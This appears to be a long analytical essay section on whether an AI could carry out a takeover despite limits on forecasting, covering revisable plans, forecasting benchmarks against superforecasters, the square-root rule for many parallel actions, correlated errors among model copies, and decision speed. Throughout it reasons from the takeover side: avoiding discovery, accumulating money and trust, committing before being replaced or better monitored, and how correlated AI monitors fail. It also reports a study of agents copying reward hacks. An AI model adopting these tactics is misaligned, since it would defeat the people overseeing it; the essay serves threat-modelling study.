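*Avoiding Misuses of Energy Economic Modelling in Climate Policymaking* (2025) recommends short-term projections where prices and technology can't be predicted far ahead. It also recommends that governments design policies they can learn as much as possible from, and revise them. An AI could do something similar by trying a tactic on a small scale before relying on it.

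In the dispute about takeover, the model weakens the argument that nobody can carry out a long project because nobody can see far ahead. If a plan is like the decision-maker's problem, neither an AI nor the people trying to stop it would lose much by being unable to see beyond ten periods, since they would hardly use longer forecasts anyway.

### Adding an opponent

In Millner and Heyen's model, the ideal value of X changes for reasons unrelated to what the decision-maker does, and no opponent is trying to defeat the decision-maker. Millner and Heyen say the model fits individuals and firms better than large entities whose actions strongly affect what they are uncertain about. A small country can treat the climate as beyond its control when it plans how to adapt, but the world as a whole cannot do so when it chooses its emissions. An AI with any prospect of taking over the world would also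 be large in this sense, because governments and companies would respond to what it did.

An opponent can also make it harder to change course, as well as acting unpredictably. For example, a company might require human approval for every change in what its AI system does, or a bank might freeze an account after an unusual transfer. In the model, α is a fixed feature of the world, but in a contest each side has a reason to raise it for the other.

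The model also has no fatal mistakes. Being far from the ideal is expensive, but the decision-maker always gets another turn. An AI that made a suspicious move might be shut down. To see how this changes the value of accuracy, suppose that in the 30-day example each wrong choice carries a 10% chance of discovery, which ends the attempt. With daily revision, the better forecaster has a 1% chance of discovery each day and the weaker one a 3% chance. Their chances of getting through the month undiscovered are

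0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% and 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40%.

If both commit on the first day, each faces a 5% daily chance of discovery once it starts guessing, and their chances of lasting the month fall to about 26% and 24%. When mistakes are fatal, short-range accuracy is therefore very valuable to an agent that can revise its plan, but nearly worthless to one that can't.

### Plans that cannot be revised

People have to take some actions before anyone can know the results. Farmers are the standard example, and the AEA summary contrasts them with Millner and Heyen's planners. A farmer chooses a crop at the start of the season and cannot switch two months later when the rain fails. A forecast for the whole season would help the farmer much more than a perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather.

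Barak and Edelman also describe a committed plan, the kind of strategy they doubt would work. A firm would have to follow their AI chief executive's strategy for years, with no measurable progress, before seeing the benefits, and they think experienced boards would be unlikely to trust it so blindly. If the benefits lie beyond the horizon and nobody can revise the strategy along the way, the argument from chaos applies fully, and a much better forecaster would have only a small advantage.

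But a long-term strategy need not fix every step in advance. In Barak and Edelman's own comparison, the queen sacrifice in chess, the player cannot take the queen back but can choose every later move after seeing the opponent's reply, as chess programs do. An AI chief executive could likewise change its strategy every week while still aiming at a goal ten years away.

A takeover would probably combine both kinds of action. An AI could earn money, gain access to computers and win people's trust in small steps, dropping whatever failed, but it could not make people forget an open attack. Better short-range forecasts would help a great deal with the preparation, but how much they would help with the attack would depend on how soon its outcome became clear.

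In the 30-day example, a commitment of up to five days carries no penalty, because it ends within the forecast horizon. An attack that succeeded or failed within a few days might be similar, but one that depended on how governments behaved over the following year would not be. An AI that could wait could also attack only when the near future looked favourable. But while it waited, the developer might replace it or monitor it better. An AI that expected this might have to commit early, using a forecast it would rather not rely on.

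Humans make commitments too. A government that passes a law or a company that builds a data centre may need years to change course, and an AI that could adjust its plans every day would have an advantage over them even if it forecast no better than they did. People can reduce this disadvantage by keeping some decisions easy to reverse, for example by retaining the ability to shut down an AI system after deploying it.

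## AI against human forecasters

An AI's lead over capable people could be as large as the better forecaster's lead in the 30-day example only if those people's forecasts leave enough room for improvement. The sceptic's argument requires that room to be small.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit it sets. They are most confident of this when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that machines play chess far better than people, but attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real-world tasks.

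Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their prediction is not quite precise. Human forecasters are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen noticeably more or less often than that. A large and lasting AI lead would clearly prove Kapoor and Narayanan wrong, but they leave open whether an AI that beat people only by avoiding such errors would do so.

### The Brier score

Forecasting contests commonly grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election. If the candidate wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the candidate loses, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

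Now suppose that 70% is the best forecast anyone could make. Over many such elections, a forecaster who says 70% gets an average score of

(0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21.

This is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 60% instead averages 0.22. In general, if the best possible forecast is p and the actual forecast is f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Nobody can reduce the first term. The second is how much a better forecaster could improve on that forecaster's average score. Being ten percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the average, while the result of a single election changes the score by 0.40, so it takes a great many questions to show that one good forecaster is better than another. Nobody can tell from a score how much of it better forecasting could remove, because nobody knows p, the true probability.

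### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead in October 2025. The best model then was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101.

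By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be about a 41% probability of a gap at least as large as the one FRI observed. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the probability was between 14% and 16%.

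Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. FRI thinks these questions are in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of data, and 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on those questions in the preliminary rankings.

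FRI says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap heavily. It also warns that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that the statistical method used to compare their scores with newer ones becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

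### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old baseline. In its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters compete with AI bots on the same questions in the same season. The spring 2026 season had 99 shared questions. Metaculus gave the professionals three days per question and let them read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing what the professionals had said. Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, so a bot could not be selected because of luck on the shared ones.

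If the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

For example, if the bots said 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score about −15. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for every season in which the two teams competed.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
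|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

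Only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the same season. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

The Metaculus Cup ranks individual people and bots together on about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. During the summer Cup, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the provisional standings of 20 August, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen,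 so he is not a neutral observer.

In November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) among the contests in which AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. With only fifty questions and such evenly matched leaders, luck strongly affects who finishes first, so the results of several contests together are more informative than any one ranking.

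### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) disputes FRI's claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. It points out that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters in that round made their forecasts largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

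This is a serious problem for ForecastBench, particularly as a test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which was mainly about teams. It matters less for FutureEval, where the Pros can see each other's work and compete in the same season as the bots. Good Judgment said in July that the Pros had won all of Metaculus's contests by a large margin, but in September Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the near-tie in the spring season.

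Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data, and that few resemble the novel situations its clients ask about.

Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI at one point put it below 90%. The Fed cut rates. One correct forecast proves little, but Good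 Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much ForecastBench's entrants add to the market price. On each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's, so an entrant that submitted the market price on the day forecasts were due would score zero. Of the 527 entrants Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than that. None did reliably better after Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

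This standard is a little harsh. Dominus writes of the price that entrants were given, but ForecastBench compares them with a more accurate price from ten days later. Using the older price makes a modest difference, but 204 of the 273 entrants on the leaderboard still did no better than someone who had copied it.

ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading systems, forecast much better when they are given the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains the Brier Index, the scale on which FRI now reports results, where constant answers of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the market price, the baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9.

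*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group called Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar result by another method. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, forecasts from leading models added almost no information to market prices, and this did not change over two years as models grew larger. In the one round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters added far more, although they had seen the market prices too.

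A system can therefore match the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions largely by staying close to an accurate market price. FutureEval is better evidence of independent skill because the Pros' forecasts are hidden, though a bot may still find a betting price elsewhere for some questions. Astral Codex Ten notes that some companies report profits from betting against market prices. However, a bot that searches hundreds of markets for pricing mistakes can make money without being more accurate than the market on the average question.

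### A ceiling or a rising line

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out two hypotheses about AI forecasting. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off at or slightly above the human level. If they are not, AI may pass that level and keep improving, as it did in chess. Both hypotheses imply a period in which the best people and the best AI systems are about equally good, so parity in 2026 fits either one. Scott Alexander gives continued improvement a probability of about 70%.

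Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of forecasts about sports results and film takings, argues that there is a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. In the study, prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport and 6% smaller for films. Bettors had money at stake and still found little that the models had missed, which may mean there was little more to find.

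Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, prediction markets' Brier scores were 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the Pros' scores were 0.13 better than that baseline. This shows that world events are more predictable than sport, but not how much people still fail to predict that could be predicted.

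Alexander also roughly estimated how much forecasting could still improve, on a scale where random guessing scores −20, the average person 0, the Pros 35 and perfect foresight about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, may score between 40 and 50, though the upper figure relies on the team's own account of its record. If that is right, people can forecast better than the Pros do. If AI improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If human forecasters are as far from the best possible forecasting as chess champions are from perfect play, AI could reach 85.

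These scores correspond to modest changes in probability. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the AI that scores 56 would forecast 54%, and the one that scores 85 would forecast 62%. Alexander calls some of the conversions napkin maths, and nobody knows whether chess is a good guide to politics. Still, the estimates illustrate that AI could be clearly better than people at forecasting and remain very uncertain about most events.

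Forecasts of AI progress are a reason to doubt that people already predict every subject as well as it can be predicted. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Some experts dispute that this is a general pattern. But if forecasters keep missing in the same direction, they could reduce their error by correcting for it.

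The FutureEval scores don't yet favour either hypothesis. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more point by summer. This could be the start of a plateau, but the margin of error is wide. A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about three points, so the bots could have been anywhere from six points behind the Pros to six points ahead.

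How the gap changes as models improve would distinguish the hypotheses. If the bots moved ahead of the Pros and their lead kept growing for several seasons, Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction would have failed. If the bots stayed within a few points of the Pros for two years while AI improved quickly at other tasks, the prediction would look much stronger. A small but steady lead would be harder to interpret, since it might come from better calibration alone. Alexander expects fairly clear evidence within a year and decisive evidence within two. Quadrupling the number of questions would also help, by roughly halving the standard error.

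A plateau in AI accuracy may not mark a limit on prediction, because a bot that mostly repeats the market price will stop improving once it matches the market, even if more accurate forecasts are possible. The best test would give people and AI the same new questions at the same time and hide market prices from both.

### Distant and conditional questions

The contests provide little evidence about the forecasts that long-term planning needs most. In FutureEval's spring season, questions opened between January and April and resolved by the end of May, so every forecast was for less than five months ahead. Sotala cited figures for human forecasters at much longer range. Similar figures for AI would help to test Barak and Edelman's claim that extra ability is worth less at longer range, but they are scarce.

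Long-range forecasts are also slow to check. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. The agreement is some evidence that the AI systems can reason like a superforecaster, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can score them until 2040.

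A planner also needs answers to conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. To choose between two actions, it has to estimate the consequences of each. FRI tested AI on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions and would improve gradually. FRI expects a new benchmark to give a better measure within months.

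Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the economy tends to be bad in the year after the Democrats win an American election. Their victory may have harmed it, or voters may have chosen them because it was already doing badly. The planner needs to know which, because changing the election result would change the economy only in the first case. The planner could find out by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. With ten yes-or-no circumstances there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

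Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner to check a causal forecast, which predicts how a choice would change the outcome. FRI is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build and expand civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the real distribution of outcomes for each choice. The game is easier to predict than the world, so the AI's accuracy in the game will not carry over to real events. Alexander suggests that the difference in accuracy between ordinary and causal forecasts might carry over.

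## Acting in many places at once

An AI that forecasts no better than the best people could still apply its forecasts in far more places. Its breadth is the number of separate matters it can attend to and act on at once. A small advantage often fails to decide a single contest, but an AI with a small advantage in each of thousands of contests is almost certain to win more than it loses, without having to forecast further ahead.

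### The square-root rule

Imagine a gambler who wins 51% of bets at even odds and stakes $1 on each. The gambler's edge e, the average gain per bet, is

(0.51 × $1) − (0.49 × $1) = $0.02.

Each bet wins or loses $1, so its standard deviation s, the usual measure of spread, is almost exactly $1. That is about fifty times the edge, so the result of any one bet is mostly luck.

Over n bets the average gains simply add up, to n × e. The spread grows more slowly, because some of the good luck cancels some of the bad. If the results are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to n × s², so the spread of the total is s√n. The ratio of gain to spread is therefore

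ne / (s√n) = (e/s) × √n.

After 100 bets, the gambler expects to be $2 ahead, with a standard deviation of $10, and is behind about 40% of the time. After 10,000 bets, the expected gain is $200 and the standard deviation is $100, so the gambler is behind only if the result is more than two standard deviations below average. The total closely follows a bell curve, so this happens about 2.3% of the time. After 100,000 bets, the chance of being behind is less than one in a billion.

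Placing more bets can make up for a smaller edge. A gambler with half a rival's edge gets the same ratio of average gain to spread by placing four times as many bets, and earns twice as much on average. If two gamblers have the same edge and one places 100 bets while the other places 10,000, the second finishes with more money about 98% of the time, even though they forecast equally well.

The rule makes losses reliable too. If the gambler pays a fee of three cents a bet, the average result becomes a loss of one cent, and after 100,000 bets the gambler is almost certainly behind. Even a gambler who wins most bets can lose money. *We built an AI trading bot for prediction markets* (2026), from the podcast Built This Week, describes a bot that won 66% of its bets and still lost money after fees and other market effects. Someone who pays 70 cents each for contracts that pay $1 two times in three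 loses, on average, more than three cents per contract, even before fees.

### When the results are correlated

Actions by the same competitor are rarely independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two bets, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always win or lose together. Each pair of bets then adds 2ρs² to the variance of the total. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance becomes

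ns² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and the ratio of gain to spread becomes

e√n / (s√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

A correlation of 0.001 between any two bets would be very hard to notice. But 10,000 bets form about 50 million pairs, and together these small correlations greatly change the gambler's chance of being behind. The table gives that chance, assuming the total still follows a bell curve.

| Number of bets | Independent results | Correlation of 0.001 |
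|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 27% |
| 100,000 | less than one in a billion | 26% |

However many bets the gambler places, the ratio of gain to spread never exceeds e/(s√ρ), which is about 0.63 here. Another way to put this is that n correlated bets are as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.001, the 10,000 bets are worth 909 independent bets, and no number of them is worth more than 1,000. Close to that ceiling, further breadth adds to the average gain but hardly makes it more reliable. A better forecast still does. If the gambler won 52% of bets instead of 51%, the chance of being behind after a very large number of them would fall from 26% to about 10%.

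Investors know the square-root rule as the "fundamental law of active management", which Richard Grinold published in 1989. As Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, explains it,

IR = IC × √BR.

The information ratio (IR) is the amount by which a fund beats its benchmark, divided by the risk it takes to do so. The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens. Grinold's version of breadth (BR) counts only independent bets, and CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* (2025) measures it in independent decisions per year. A manager with an IC of 0.10 who makes 25 such decisions a year has an IR of 0.5, and so does a manager with an IC of 0.05 who makes 100.

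According to Menchero, many investors wrongly use the number of shares in a portfolio as its breadth, and so expect better results than they get. Ding and Martin (2017), in *The fundamental law of active management*, allow a manager's skill to vary from one period to the next, so that in a bad period many forecasts fail together. If σ is the standard deviation of the IC over time, the information ratio for N shares is

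IC × √N / √(1 − IC² + Nσ²),

which can never exceed IC/σ. With an average IC of 0.05 and a σ of 0.10, a manager who follows 1,000 shares has a ratio of 0.48, where Grinold's formula would give 1.58. Following every share in the world would raise it only to 0.50.

A later version of the law multiplies the result by a "transfer coefficient", which is less than 1 if rules prevent the manager from holding the best portfolio. A fund that may not bet against shares, for example, gains less from forecasting that a share will fall. Restrictions on an AI would work similarly. If it needed someone's permission to act, it might follow thousands of matters at once but gain little from most of them.

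### More openings and more attempts

A competitor that can follow more markets also has more opportunities to choose from. Suppose one market in a hundred has a badly wrong price on a given day. Someone who follows ten markets finds such a price about once every ten days, while an AI that follows 1,000 finds about ten a day and can bet on the best of them. Following more markets can therefore increase the average edge per bet as well as the number of bets.

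A person has limited hours for forecasting. Michigan Public's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026) describes Logan Sudeith, a 25-year-old former risk analyst who spends about 100 hours a week on prediction markets and says he made $100,000 in a month. He could not double those hours, since a week has only 168. The owner of an AI system can run as many copies as they can pay for. When Scott Alexander tried a commercial AI forecaster for Astral Codex Ten, it took five minutes and $8 to produce a forecast that cited 212 sources. At that price, 300 forecasts a week would cost $2,400.

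Breadth helps in a different way when many attempts are possible and a single success is enough. If each attempt has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%. An actor that usually fails can therefore be likely to succeed when one success is enough, but not when a plan requires every step to succeed.

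The calculation assumes that a failed attempt neither ruins the actor nor warns the opponent. That is reasonable for someone who sends a business proposal to 20 investors, since a refusal costs little and the other investors need never hear of it. It is a poor assumption for 20 attempts to break into the same bank. Suppose each failure carries a 10% chance of discovery, which ends the campaign. An attempt then succeeds with a probability of 5%, ends the campaign with a probability of 9.5%, and otherwise leaves the actor free to try again. The chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 64% to 33%. Even unlimited attempts would raise it only to

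0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%.

An actor able to make all 20 attempts at once could avoid part of this problem, because the opponent would have no chance to react to one attempt before the others were made. But the actor could not learn from one failure before making the next attempt, and it would have to survive the response to all 20 together.

### The Kalshi account

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). The money would have had to double about every two weeks. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026), Agarwal, an investor in Preseen, names the developer as Preseen co-founder Theo Summer and gives the figure as roughly $1.9 million, earned before the company existed.

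Alexander attributes much of such success to speed and diligence. Plenty of people can beat a prediction market, but they may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet. They can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do the same work for hundreds of markets a week.

A small edge could produce a gain of this size. At 300 bets a week, seven months allow about 9,000 bets. A gambler who won 52.5% of even bets, and staked 5% of the current balance on each in turn, would typically turn $35 into about $2.7 million, ignoring fees. Luck would matter a lot, because one standard deviation of bad luck would leave only about $24,000. The real bets must have differed from this example, since 5% of $2 million is $100,000, far more than Alexander's thinly traded markets could absorb.

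Neither account of the story includes trading records, and both probably depend on what the developer said. People whose bots lost $35 have less reason to tell anyone, so even if the story is true, it gives little idea of how often such a strategy works.

Alexander asked the developer whether he could repeat the feat and reach $200 billion. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. In the square-root rule, the gambler's edge stays the same however many bets he makes, but a real trader uses up the best opportunities first. Acting in many places at once also gives an AI less of a relative advantage once its rivals can do it too. If the people opposing an AI can run thousands of AI agents of their own, the AI's advantage depends on how many more it can run and how well each side uses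 them.

### Whether copies act independently

The easiest way for an AI to act in many places at once is to run many copies of itself. If the copies tend to make the same mistakes, they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent actors.

Two copies of a model often fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of AI agents on tasks in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same small open model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it further.

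Repeating the work does not solve the problem. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had an AI agent read the same evidence many times and found a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. By the formula for correlated bets, averaging any number of such readings reduces these errors no more than averaging about 1.4 independent ones would. A method that treated the reports as independent became badly overconfident. Its range of likely values contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32.

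More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their copies share a larger fraction of the mistakes that remain. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each model read the start of a game and had to work out which of two conventions each player used to interpret hints. For players who had received a hint, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies were all wrong about the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have been 3.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Opus 5.5. By this measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. At its highest reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as much text per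 answer, but its copies' errors still overlapped just as much.

Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so trying every model would not have solved those. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that programs written by different AI agents, even in different programming languages, often failed on the same inputs.

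Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for correlated bets to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the figure above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

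People also share errors, so an AI is not necessarily at a disadvantage. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on similar tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. In data from the Good Judgment Project, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three human forecasters were all wrong roughly 2.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, shared more errors than those on different teams, but having the same training made no difference.

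Most of these experiments gave every copy the same question. Copies that bet on different markets answer different questions, so their results are probably much less correlated. But as the gambler's case shows, even a correlation of 0.001 matters over thousands of bets. If a model slightly overestimates how often governments fall, every copy that bets on whether a government will fall will tend to lose for the same reason.

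Many attempts at one goal are more exposed to shared errors. Suppose that all 20 of an AI's attempts depend on one assumption about its opponent, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being right. Each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding if the assumption is right and no chance if it is wrong. A single attempt still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is only about 10%, instead of the 64% it would be if the attempts were independent.

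An AI could try to make its agents differ. According to Agarwal, Preseen keeps its agents' errors uncorrelated by having them work separately from primary records before it combines their estimates. In the Hanabi experiment, a team of different Claude models was less accurate on average than a team of Opus 5.5 copies, but its three observers were all wrong together less often, 7.5% of the time against 9% for the copies. Mixing models has a drawback for an AI trying to take over, because a different model might not share its goals.

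Agents that exchange work can also become more alike over time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, even though nothing marked the cheats as accepted. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but ended at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

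The result varied a great deal between models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Still, if an AI relied on thousands of communicating agents, one bad idea could spread to many of them, and keeping them apart to prevent this would make them harder to coordinate.

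People opposing an AI would face the same problem if they used AI systems to monitor it. Nine monitors that shared errors as much as Kohli's judges would be only about as informative as two independent ones, so their agreement would be less reassuring than it looked. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

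## Deciding faster than an opponent

Running many copies lets an AI act in more places than its opponents can, and it may also act sooner in each place. A competitor's decision cycle is the time it takes to interpret a change it has observed, choose a response and carry it out. A thermostat's cycle can take seconds, while a government's may take months, much of it spent on consultation and approval.

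In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a set of briefings dating from 1987, the US Air Force colonel John Boyd divided the decision cycle into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means fitting a new observation into what one already knows. Boyd advised working at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting "inside" the adversary's cycle, so that the situation changes again before the adversary has finished responding to the last change. He expected this to confuse the adversary, whose picture of events would no longer match what was happening. One of his examples was Germany's rapid invasion of France in 1940, when the French were relying on the fixed defences of the Maginot Line.

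Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down, according to the book's editor, Grant Hammond. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* quotes Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney, who warns that a focus on absolute speed can mislead, because Boyd was describing how opposing loops interact. For example, a one-hour cycle is fast only if the opponent's takes longer.

### Acting on old information

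Speed can do the work of better prediction even if both sides have the same forecast horizon. Suppose that errors about some situation double every six hours, and that two opponents observe it equally well at the same moment. One acts 24 hours later, after the error has doubled four times, so it works with

2^(24/6) = 16

times the initial error. The other acts after an hour, with only

2^(1/6) ≈ 1.12

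times the initial error. To act on equally accurate information, the slower opponent would need instruments about 14 times as precise.

If a forecast stays useful until its error has grown a hundredfold, it lasts about 40 hours for both sides. But the faster side acts with 39 of those hours left, while the slower side has only 16.

How much speed helps depends on how quickly the situation changes. The table shows how many times larger the error has become by the time a competitor acts.

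| Time for errors to double | Acts after 24 hours | Acts after 1 hour | Acts after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 million | 2 | 1.01 |
| 6 hours | 16 | 1.12 | 1.002 |
| 30 days | 1.02 | 1.001 | 1.00002 |

When prediction errors take a month to double, someone who acts the next day has almost the same information as someone who acts within a minute. When they double every six hours, cutting the decision cycle from a day to an hour reduces error growth from sixteenfold to about 12%, and cutting it further to a minute can remove only that remaining 12%. Most of the benefit of speed therefore comes from keeping up with the situation when the opponent can't, so an AI that thinks a million times faster than people doesn't have a millionfold advantage.

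The calculation leaves out changes the competitors themselves cause. An AI that acts every hour can make 24 moves while an opponent that acts once a day makes one. Even if the outside world hardly changes, the opponent may be responding to a position the AI left many moves ago. This effect is closer to what Boyd had in mind, and it could make speed valuable in situations that would otherwise change slowly.

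### Speed, prediction and strength

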